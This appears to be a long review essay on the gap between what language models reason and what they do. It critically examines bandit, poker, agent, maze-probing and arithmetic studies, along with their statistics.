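UCB(a) = average reward from a so far + α √(ln t / N(a))

and presses the button with the highest score. N(a) is the number of times the player has pressed a, and α is a constant that sets how much exploring is worth. The first term favours buttons that have paid well. The second is a bonus for buttons that the player has seldom pressed and so knows little about. If the player has never pressed a button, N(a) is zero and the bonus is infinite, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

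Suppose a player with three buttons has made five presses, and α is √2.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | UCB score | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 + √(2 ln 5 / 3) = 1.64 | Other |
| Blue | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 + √(2 ln 5 / 2) = 1.77 | Greedy |
| Green | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Optimal |

Schmied and colleagues define the greedy action as the button with the highest UCB score among those the player has already tried, which is blue. In ordinary usage it would be red, which has the best average. They count a button that is both greedy and optimal as optimal. Once the player has pressed green, the last untried button, the greedy button is always the optimal one, so a choice can count as greedy only while at least one button is untried.

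### What Gemma 2 did

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score and act on the scores. It played 64 games of 50 steps each. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the button that really had the highest score. They ignored small arithmetic errors because the model is bad at logarithms and square roots. The 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2 struggled with the calculation, so the measurement covers only one model.

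The next table gives the results as percentages of all steps.

| | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect rationale | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The running text reports these results inconsistently. It gives the share of correct rationales as 87% in one place and 89% in another, though the top row adds up to 90.3%. (Dropping the decimals before adding gives 89.) It also gives the share of greedy actions after a correct rationale as 58% in one place and 64% in another. The six cells add up to 100, apart from rounding, so 58.1% is a share of all steps. The share among correct rationales is 58.1/90.3, or 64%. The same division gives 24% for optimal actions, so Gemma identified the right button in about nine steps out of ten and pressed it in about a quarter of those. The preprint that Schmied and colleagues released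 in April 2025 and the later conference paper both contain these discrepancies.

The meaning of this result depends on how "greedy" is defined. A choice can count as greedy only while some button is untried, so Gemma must have had an untried button available in at least 65% of steps (58.1 plus 7.2). In those steps, it can give a correct rationale by noticing that it has never pressed some button and writing "infinite" next to it, without getting a single square root right. The 90% therefore mostly reflects the easiest part of UCB.

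The measure also counts one omission many times. Suppose a player with ten buttons presses nine of them once each and then follows UCB perfectly among those nine for the remaining 41 steps. All 41 steps, or 82% of the game, count as greedy, although the player's only mistake was to neglect one button. We can therefore infer from the 58% how long Gemma neglected buttons, but we can infer little about how many separate lapses it made. The neglect is still a fault, because Gemma could have corrected it at every step and usually wrote down the reason to do so.

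### Where the reasoning breaks

Schmied and colleagues print one of Gemma's responses in full. The model had pressed the blue button four times, the green button seven times, and the others not at all. It wrote out the upper confidence bound (UCB) formula and calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. The correct values are about 1.58 and 1.62. It gave the other buttons infinite scores and wrote, "We'll explore these later". Despite the infinite scores, it then stated that green had the highest UCB value, and pressed green.

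The action here matches the sentence before it, but that sentence names the wrong score as the highest in the list. A grader who judged the rationale by that sentence instead of by the scores would have marked it wrong, and this case would not have counted as an example of the knowing-doing gap.

Gemma also added an explanation that gets UCB backwards. According to the explanation, the formula gives green a higher value because seven observations make its average "more reliable" than blue's. In UCB, more observations mean a smaller bonus. Schmied and colleagues offer the response as a case of a model that knows the algorithm and acts against it, but the explanation suggests that the model's knowledge was faulty too. This is only one response, and the automatic scoring didn't cover explanations, so we can't tell how common the mistake was.

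Poker experiments give better evidence on where actions depart from reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents estimated their equity (roughly, the share of the pot they could expect to win), restated a rule comparing it with a threshold, announced a decision and then acted. The announced decision and the action almost always matched. With DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, they differed in 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. The errors arose before the announcement. In the main experiment, 38% of them came from a badly wrong equity estimate and 29% were close calls near the threshold. In the other 33%, the agent stated plausible inputs and the correct rule but announced a decision that did not follow from them. Typically, its stated equity justified continuing, but it described its hand as weak or "not significantly above" the threshold and played safe.

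If this pattern is general, the name "knowing-doing gap" is slightly misleading, because the model does what it says it will do, but its conclusion doesn't reliably follow from its reasons. The final sentence of a rationale would then predict an agent's next action better than the reasoning before it.

### Misunderstanding, habit or format

Unreadable answers probably don't explain the gap between the model's reasoning and its actions. The program replaces any answer it can't read with a random press, so a correct choice written in the wrong form would be lost. But in a ten-button version of the game, Gemma 2 27B never gave an invalid answer when it reasoned first, and no model that Schmied and colleagues tested gave invalid answers more than about 3% of the time. Random presses would also land on untried buttons fairly often, and Gemma rarely pressed those.

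Misunderstanding is harder to rule out, given what Gemma wrote about reliability. In stronger prompts, Schmied and colleagues told the model to prioritise untried buttons and explained that a button with an infinite score is strictly better than any other. They report that the findings "remained similar" but give no figures. A model that had only misunderstood UCB should have improved a good deal once it was told what to press.

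The best-supported explanation is that the model keeps returning to buttons that have already produced rewards, which Gemma does with or without UCB. When Schmied and colleagues let it play without mentioning the algorithm, it tried an average of 6.5 buttons out of ten, and about nine out of 20. It did nearly all its exploring in the first ten steps, and extending the game to 100 steps did not lead it to explore more. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families levelled off in the same way. The smallest Gemma also tends to repeat whichever button appears most often in the history, even one with low rewards. It did so in 96% of cases in a separate test, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

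The wording of the game also matters. With numbered arms instead of coloured buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried almost nine out of ten. The two games are mathematically identical, so a model guided by an understanding of why exploring is useful should treat them alike. Perhaps numbers help because they have an order, which makes a skipped one easier to notice.

Schmied and colleagues also tested what happens if the player has to try every button once at the start. They measured performance by regret, the total reward a player loses compared with someone who always presses the best button. This change reduced regret more than any other they tried. In the 2025 preprint, they write that Gemma 2 27B almost closes the gap to UCB. In the conference paper, they report only large improvements, but still conclude that models act near-optimally when they have enough information.

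The result shows that Gemma can read the history and pick a good button from it. It does not show that Gemma can follow UCB, because the forced first round removes the only situation in which the main failure can occur. Once every button has a reward beside it, the greedy button is by definition the optimal one, and a player who always presses the button that looks best will do fairly well in the remaining steps.

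Neglecting a button is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. In the game with 20 buttons, Gemma 2 9B and 27B finished with less regret than UCB, because UCB spends the first 20 of its 50 presses trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game. But the player is told that there are 50 steps and asked for the largest total, and leaving some buttons alone was a better way to get it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the main experiment, where the instruction was to act according to UCB.

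### Training the model on its own reasoning

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious remedy. It adjusts the model's weights so that text which led to higher rewards becomes more likely. Schmied and colleagues used it to train Gemma 2 2B and 9B on rationales the models wrote themselves, using a pool of 512 bandits, and tested them on new bandits. The reward was whatever the chosen button returned, with a penalty of 5 if the answer named no valid button, and did not depend on whether the reasoning was correct.

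The training helped modestly. In the ten-button game, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points after an initial fall, and its regret decreased. In short histories, the share of presses that repeated the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button worked better, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The trained models still explored less well than a bandit algorithm. In one setting, the trained 9B model did worse than the untrained one, possibly because exploring loses more reward than it gains over 50 steps.

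Schmied and colleagues say in their abstract that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, which is a reasonable inference from indirect evidence. They report the comparison of rationales with actions only for the 27B model before any training, while the training results come from the smaller models, which struggled even to produce UCB scores. Lower regret and wider exploration show that the trained models' actions improved, but not how often a trained model reasons that one button is best and then presses another.

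Another of their experiments shows more directly what a rationale contributes. They generated games played by UCB itself and trained models to imitate them, using either the presses alone or the presses with the worked calculation. Both kinds of training brought regret down to about the level of UCB, so a model can learn to act like the algorithm without writing out the calculation. Written reasoning mattered much more when the model had to find a good strategy by trial and error. Without it, the 2B model trained by reinforcement learning barely matched the untrained model that used reasoning.

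### Two smaller measurements

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train small models to answer questions about scientific papers. Their method makes the model draft a plan before it starts searching, and rewards the plan and the solution separately. To see whether this narrows the knowing-doing gap, they ran a three-button version of the bandit on their 7-billion-parameter model and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they had started from, in 64 games of 50 steps.

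When its reasoning was correct, PaperGuide chose the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model. But reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of PaperGuide's steps and 13.7% of the original's, so the 50.3% and 41.6% figures are based on about 530 and 440 steps. The effective samples are even smaller because steps from the same game resemble each other. Picking one of three buttons at random would be right in 33% of steps, so most of the incorrect rationales presumably failed in a more basic way than favoring the wrong button, such as not giving usable scores.

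Wang and colleagues report how often the model identifies the best button and then fails to choose it. PaperGuide did this in 8.2% of all steps and the original model in 8.0%, so the failure did not become less frequent. PaperGuide's conversion rate is higher because it both reasoned and chose correctly in more steps, which is a welcome but separate improvement.

The market study, *Scaffolding the Strategist*, has a similar problem with its best result. Each of its percentages is based on 27 responses, from three questions asked three times in each of three wordings. GPT-5-mini described and executed correct strategies equally often when it had to state the principles and derive predictions before deciding. Without these steps, it described a correct strategy 10 times and executed one 5 times. With them, it did each 7 times. The gap closed because correct descriptions fell by three and correct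 executions rose by two.

The study's separate gap figures fell from eight to four. If they count responses that described the right strategy without carrying it out, the structure may have helped with some of them, though four responses in 27 are too few to support a firm conclusion. Carrying out a strategy in these tasks is also harder than pressing a button. It can require working out a rival's hidden costs from its prices, for instance, and the study attributes GPT-4.1-mini's failures to limited capability.

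Another question in the study produced results closer to the poker pattern. The models had to infer from sales figures whether customers' travel costs rose in proportion to distance or to its square. GPT-5-mini scored 5.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but only 3.6 for its conclusion, because it often made the right diagnostic comparison and then gave the wrong classification. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and weaker model, scored above 8 for both.

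### Frontier agents in 2026

Schmied and colleagues left the strongest models to future work, and nobody appears to have run their test on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest equivalent is in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which compares the plans that models wrote for a sealed-bid auction with the bids they made. In this auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best plan is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because overbidding risks winning at a price above that value and underbidding risks losing a bargain. GPT-5 gave a formal version of this argument as its main reason in 55% of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 in 43% and GPT-5 mini in 36%. The listed difference between bid and value is $0.00 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. These two models, at least, seem to have no gap between reasoning and action when the conclusion is a single number they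 have already been given.

Reasoning before acting also helps with tools. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models had to judge whether a task needed an external tool and, separately, to call the tool when it did. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 43 percentage points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2 points. These are also net figures, in which opposite mismatches cancel out, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of 41 points.

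The gap is much more visible in longer tasks, where the right action depends on many facts. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision in an agent's task with factual questions about the same situation, which the model answers independently. For every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, the most common error was to answer the factual questions correctly but choose the wrong action. The study separated several causes by rewriting the situations. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts scattered through the text, sometimes it was distracted by an irrelevant cue, and sometimes it chose the wrong sub-goal. "Knowing" means less here than it did in the bandit task, because a model can answer every factual question without having worked out what to do.

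The same caution applies to *STOCKTAKE* (2026), in which models manage a company's stock through supply disruptions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at a port. Six weeks later, it had been out of stock for two weeks but was still holding back sea orders, citing 104 units in transit, even though the congestion was delaying its shipments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure, ordering 80 units when demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. GPT-5.4 underreacted to spikes in freight prices. It named them in its rationales, but in 87% of the runs that contained one, it never used the option to lock in a rate.

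All three models identified the problem, but none worked out the right response. Sonnet's decision followed from the reason it gave, but that reason was bad. The three models misjudged what a correct diagnosis implied, whereas Gemma failed to press a button that ranked first in its own figures.

*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) found a comparable drop when models had to apply procedures they could largely describe. It tests whether models know the checklists of famous investors, such as Warren Buffett's rule to reject any company whose business lies outside one's competence before looking at its figures. Frontier models scored about 0.77 at reconstructing the steps and between 0.57 and 0.62 at applying them to a scenario. Chen and Qu describe the results as preliminary, and the scores may be lower on the scenarios simply because those questions are harder.

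In some agents, one copy of a model plans and another acts. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested whether the two copies agree about the current state of the task, such as what is on the screen. They disagreed in 26.5% of cases when both were Claude Opus 5 and in 41.6% when both were GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus, chance variation between answers explains little of this, because the two roles disagreed 23 percentage points more often than repeated answers from a single role did. When the models received the state as structured text instead of screenshots, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the disagreement came from reading the screen. The actor often carried out the planner's sub-goals despite disagreeing about the state. Of the cases where it followed every sub-goal, 83% contained at least one such disagreement.

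An agent can follow its plan while holding different beliefs about the situation from those the plan reflects, and comparing plans with actions would miss this. Asking the agent what it believes only produces more text, which may not match its beliefs either, so some researchers also estimate those beliefs from the agent's activations, as in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026).

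## What a model represents and what it does with it

An agent that walks into a wall may have failed to register the wall, or it may have registered it and moved anyway. The two failures look the same from outside, but a clearer description of the surroundings would help only with the first. One way to tell them apart is to use a probe, a classifier that tries to read the wall's position from the model's activations at the moment of the bad move. If it succeeds, the model had the information and something went wrong later.

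In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried this in a maze made of a 9-by-9 grid of text characters. The model, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but nothing about its earlier moves. It wrote some reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down. The experiment covered 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

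### Reading the state of the maze

Okcu and colleagues trained separate probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. The probes read either the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, or the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the move. The table gives their accuracy on states that were not in their training data. The grid has 39 open squares, so a random guess at the position would be right 2.6% of the time.

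| What the probe had to name | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| A square at most one step away | 95.5% | 60.8% |

These probes measure only what three tokens carry, and by the end of the reasoning those tokens may carry mostly information about the next move. The grid is still in the prompt, where attention heads can access it at any time. The lower accuracy after reasoning therefore does not show that the model can no longer determine its position.

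The probes also missed information that the model could report. In 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether each neighbouring square was blocked, and it was right every time. Probes on its activations were right in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the direction. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Splitting a bad move into two parts

The probes give a probability for every state that the agent might be in, and Okcu and colleagues treat these probabilities as the agent's belief. To judge a move against this belief, they also need to know how much the model values each state. They infer this from its choices, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They give each state s a value g(s) and assume the model picks a move with a probability proportional to e^(g(s′)), where s′ is the state the move leads to. They then find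 the values that make the model's actual moves most likely.

The regret of a move is the difference in value between the best available move and the one the agent made. Averaged over the states the agent might be in, it splits exactly into two parts:

Δ = R + I

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not making the best single move given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, the amount it would gain by learning its true state before moving.

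Suppose the agent is in square A or square B and can move up or right. The table gives the value of each move in each square, followed by its average value under two different beliefs.

| | In A | In B | Belief 70% A, 30% B | Belief 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move up | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Move right | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Learn the square, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

With the 70/30 belief, an agent that moves right has an expected regret of 8.8 − 4.6 = 4.2. Its expected return from moving up would have been 7.0, so R is 7.0 − 4.6 = 2.4. The remaining 1.8 is I, the regret that an agent would still have if it always followed its belief.

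These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the model's moves closer to its beliefs even though the beliefs become less precise. But a less precise belief can produce this pattern by itself. In the example, suppose the belief changes from 70/30 to 50/50 and the agent still moves right. R falls from 2.4 to 0, I rises from 1.8 to 3.0, and Δ falls from 4.2 to 3.0. All three change in the direction the study found, although the agent makes the same move and values everything as before. Reasoning may well have improved the moves, but the fall in R is weak evidence of that improvement when the probes also become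 less precise.

The inferred values are a second weakness. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for picking one of four moves at random. In a subset of the runs, the move the model favoured at a given point in its reasoning was on a shortest path 76.7% of the time. Assuming only that the model heads for the goal might therefore predict its moves better than the fitted values do, though some squares have more than one shortest path. The values were also fitted separately before and after reasoning, and the better fit after reasoning will by itself tend to lower regret.

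*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models, including gpt-oss-20b, on repeated two-move games. The prompts listed every payoff, so values didn't have to be inferred. The models weren't told how often the opponent played each move, but a probe could estimate this from their activations. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible play.

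Because the payoffs are known, this shortfall is better established than the gap in the maze. It is less clear that the models had formed a belief about the opponent. The prompt lists the past rounds, and the opponent's strategy is close to how often it made each move in them. A simple predictor that used only those rounds did nearly as well as the probe. The activations may therefore have held a record of the game without the model ever drawing a conclusion from it. The prompt also asked only for the letter of the move, so models that reason first might do better.

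### When the choice settles

To find out when gpt-oss-20b chooses a move, Okcu and colleagues cut its reasoning short at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it answer immediately. They define commitment as the point after which the forced answer never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the model changed its preferred move six times on average before that. The probability it gave to its eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

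In 753 of these decisions, the text also stated a final choice. The forced answer nearly always settled before the text did, by a median of 523 tokens. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the text counts as settled only when no later sentence mentions a different move.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found similar timing when the same model answered questions in mathematics, logic and science. It settled on an answer between 43% and 68% of the way through, depending on the test, while a Gemma 4 model settled after only 13% to 23%. They describe a sharp transition, in which one sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement with the maze study, because the average over many decisions rises smoothly if each one jumps at a different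 moment.

The text a model writes after it commits to an answer still has some influence on that answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in this later text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered the same share of numbers in the text before commitment. They call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer, but altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

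When a model settles on its answer also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a second model that read the reasoning as it appeared. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the second model could. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved together. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the maze. A model is thus more likely to have settled on its answer before writing the rationale when the question is easy, even if the rationale reads like a search. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning contains more logical flaws when confidence is high from the start than when it builds gradually.

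### Correct reports and blocked moves

When the model's preferred move in the maze changed, the accuracy of its answers about the maze rarely changed too. Okcu and colleagues studied 46 decisions, asking six questions at each point in the reasoning: whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any answer was correct. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of them all six answers were still correct.

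The six questions cover only the immediate surroundings, so an agent could answer them all correctly and still misjudge the route. That explanation is harder to apply to three other decisions, in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction. Okcu and colleagues selected these cases from the failures as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common the mistake is. They also asked the questions separately from the decision, and asking about a wall may make the model check for one that it had overlooked while choosing.

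### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice by taking the prompt from one decision and adding part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. The model mostly followed the added reasoning. It gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the original decision.

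A single added sentence could change the model's choice. When the sentence claimed that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. The written reasoning plainly influences what this model does, even when it describes a different position in the maze.

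Editing the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Copying the full activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar contrast in their games. Steering the models' activations towards a different belief only weakly affected their play, while writing a belief into the prompt changed it strongly but did not reliably improve it.

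The comparison was uneven because a transplant replaces a long stretch of text and all the activations computed from it, while an edit changes 12 tokens at one layer and leaves the original reasoning for the model to read. Okcu and colleagues also chose where to edit because a classifier could be used to predict from the activations there how settled the choice was, rather than which move the model would choose. They accept that the model may still use the information there. All their results come from one model in one toy maze, and other edits might work better.

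### Procedural hallucinations

A much simpler task produces a similar mismatch. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use the term "procedural hallucination" for a failure to follow an unambiguous instruction when the prompt contains the answer. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and the model has to give the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word several times to distract the model.

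They distinguish two kinds of error. In a gating error, the model outputs something outside the list of about 50 possible values, such as a punctuation mark. In a binding error, it outputs a value from the list, but the wrong one. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered 20% of 800 prompts correctly, and 64% of its errors were binding errors.

Karim and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's final layer to predict the correct value. The table shows how often the probe succeeded on binding errors, where the model was always wrong. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

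| Task | 256 filler tokens | 512 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys, each with its own value | 74% | 39% |
| One key set repeatedly, asking for its first value | 35% | 12% |

Like the maze experiment, the study shows that a model can give a wrong output while its activations contain the right information. But the 74% figure comes from the easiest of the four settings. In the hardest, the probe failed on nearly nine in ten errors, and the model may have lacked the value in many of those cases. The task also involves less than its name suggests, because the prompt states the value and the model only has to copy it. Karim and colleagues nevertheless introduce the problem as a failure to report a value that the model has just computed.

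In the same study, repeating the correct key and value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can copy a value from nearby text, but not that the value was available inside the model when it failed without the repetitions, because each repetition supplies the value again.

### What a successful probe can prove

Karim and colleagues conclude that the right value is present but does not get routed to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why a probe cannot establish that the value fails to reach the output. A model could always give answer A a score of 0, and give answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. It would always pick A, since 0 is the higher score. A probe could identify the correct answer every time the model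 errs, but so could anyone who looked at B's score. The information has reached the output scores, and the model errs only because B's scores are uniformly too low.

They tested for this in Pythia-1.4B, another small open model, on a similar task. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, a classifier trained on the final activations did no better than one trained only on the scores of the possible answers. The comparison is weak, because each classifier had only 20 training examples per answer and both were usually wrong. Still, they found no sign that the model loses the information when it computes the scores.

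Unlike the edits in the maze, edits to Pythia's activations worked well. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. This raised accuracy from 32% to 75%, so the direction found by the probe can control the answer. The unedited model may still choose its answers in some other way. Early in training, the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy.

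It is also difficult to decide which errors involve hidden knowledge. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) applied three methods of reading activations to factual questions that language models had got wrong. Depending on the model and the method, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 43% of the failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. If the models had almost given the readable answers, boosting the correct answer's score should have corrected those failures more easily than the others, but it did not.

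High probe accuracy can come from the way researchers assembled the data. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to identify medical emergencies in 400 short cases. The model caught 45.1% of the emergencies, while a probe scored 98.2% on AUROC, the chance of ranking a random emergency above a random harmless case. They report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, although the two figures measure different things. A better method of reading the model's replies also raised the 45.1% to 72.9%.

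The emergencies and the harmless cases also came mostly from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 emergencies, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would score about 83%. The actual probe scored 95.4% as early as the third of 28 layers. This is consistent with a reliance on writing style, though obvious medical words could also produce a high score that early.

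Even without such a flaw, a probe can pick up information that the model has no use for. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could accurately read properties that a network did not need for its task. A more direct test of whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

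## Whether explaining and doing use separate parts of the model

A model that states a rule correctly and then breaks it may have learned to state the rule and to apply it as two unconnected skills. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that this is true of language models in general. In its main example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. It answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models correctly explained that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used the same two numbers to illustrate the method, and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

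The worked example complicates this account, because Claude carried out the comparison as well as explaining it. Whether the model could do the task depended on how the question came up.

Zhang calls the split between explaining and doing "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to the architecture and training of language models. Zhang argues that tokens carry too many meanings into arithmetic, that MLPs cannot perform exact operations, and that next-token prediction never connects an instruction with its execution.

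### The meanings of 9.11

Each token enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding. Training adjusts this vector to work best on average over every context in which the token appears. Zhang argues that "9.11" therefore keeps its associations with the September 11 attacks and software releases even in arithmetic. When Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, the words "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day" and "tragedy". For "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal". The embeddings also did not follow numerical order. For example, "10" was closer to "1" (a distance of 0.20) than to "9" (0.55).

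This is weak evidence. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "9.11" has no embedding of its own. Any association with the attacks has to form in later layers, which combine the digits with the words around them and could leave the association unused when those words are about arithmetic. The prompt "9.11 is a" doesn't mention arithmetic, and a person might well continue it with "day" too. The resemblance between "10" and "1" is also unsurprising, since "1" is the first token of "10".

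Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a related error by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong when "Q:" and "A:" marked the question and answer, and always right when the question simply ended with "Answer:". The numbers have the same embeddings in both prompts, so the embeddings can't be the whole cause of the error. Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction caused the error. The model was evidently able to compare these numbers, and the format affected whether it did.

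The experiment is much narrower than it looks. Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off, which adds almost nothing to running it once. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the repair worked for only one of those pairs, 9.8 and 9.11. This is far too little evidence to support Sandoval's broader claim that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers while odd-numbered ones do other work. The model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, which favors Zhang's view because it suggests there may be something special about 9.11. But the model also failed on 10.9 and 10.11.

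### What an MLP can calculate

In Zhang's mathematical argument, the MLPs have to produce the answer to 43 × 78, which is 3354, because attention heads can only mix information from tokens already in the prompt. Zhang considers MLPs whose neurons use the ReLU curve, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at their edges, each of the form ax + by + c. The surface xy is curved everywhere, so the network can't match it exactly. Zhang concludes that training fills the MLPs with memorised pairs of questions and answers.

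The proof doesn't apply to the decimal example. To compare two numbers, a network only needs to know whether x − y is positive, and x − y is flat. Nor does the proof apply to Llama 2, the model in Zhang's own experiments. Its MLPs have gated neurons, which multiply two quantities. A gated neuron computes s(a) × b, where s(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)). It follows from this formula that s(a) − s(−a) = a, so subtracting the output of one gated neuron from that of another can give

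s(a) × b − s(−a) × b = a × b

This is exact multiplication if earlier layers supply a and b as plain quantities. The architecture allows this method, though trained models may never use it. Zhang acknowledges that the analysis may not extend beyond ReLU.

A model also doesn't have to compute exactly, because it only has to give the correct token the highest score, and it can work through a long number digit by digit. It could therefore do arithmetic without memorising answers, and other researchers have found an addition mechanism that a Llama model reuses across tasks.

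Zhang's experimental evidence for memorisation comes from 20 arithmetic problems. As LLaMA2 processed them, the similarity between its activations and their final state rose gradually, from about 0.07 in the first layers to 0.48 in the late ones. But each layer adds its output to a running total, so we would expect the similarity to rise gradually whether the model was recalling an answer or calculating it.

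### Where descriptions and calculations sit

The claim about training bears most directly on explanations. Zhang argues that next-token prediction treats "how to multiply" and "what is 23 × 17" as separate pieces of text to complete, so a model learns them in separate regions of its internal space. To test this, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms and recorded LLaMA2's vector for each:

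- an instruction, such as "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."
- an equation, such as "56 × 76 = 4256"
- a sentence with the result, such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, 4256 in total

Zhang plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that shows long vectors in two dimensions and mainly keeps close neighbours together. The instructions formed clusters well away from the other two forms. Gaps in a t-SNE plot can mislead because the method distorts larger distances, and Zhang lists relying on it as a limitation. However, Zhang also measured the distances between the average vectors directly, and the instructions were again far from both other forms.

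The separation is probably real, but it has a more ordinary explanation. The equation and the sentence about the worker both contain the answer, while the instruction describes a method, and texts that differ this much in wording and content would get different vectors in almost any model. Different activations also don't imply that the model is using different parts, just as a pocket calculator displays different digits for different sums but uses the same circuits for all of them.

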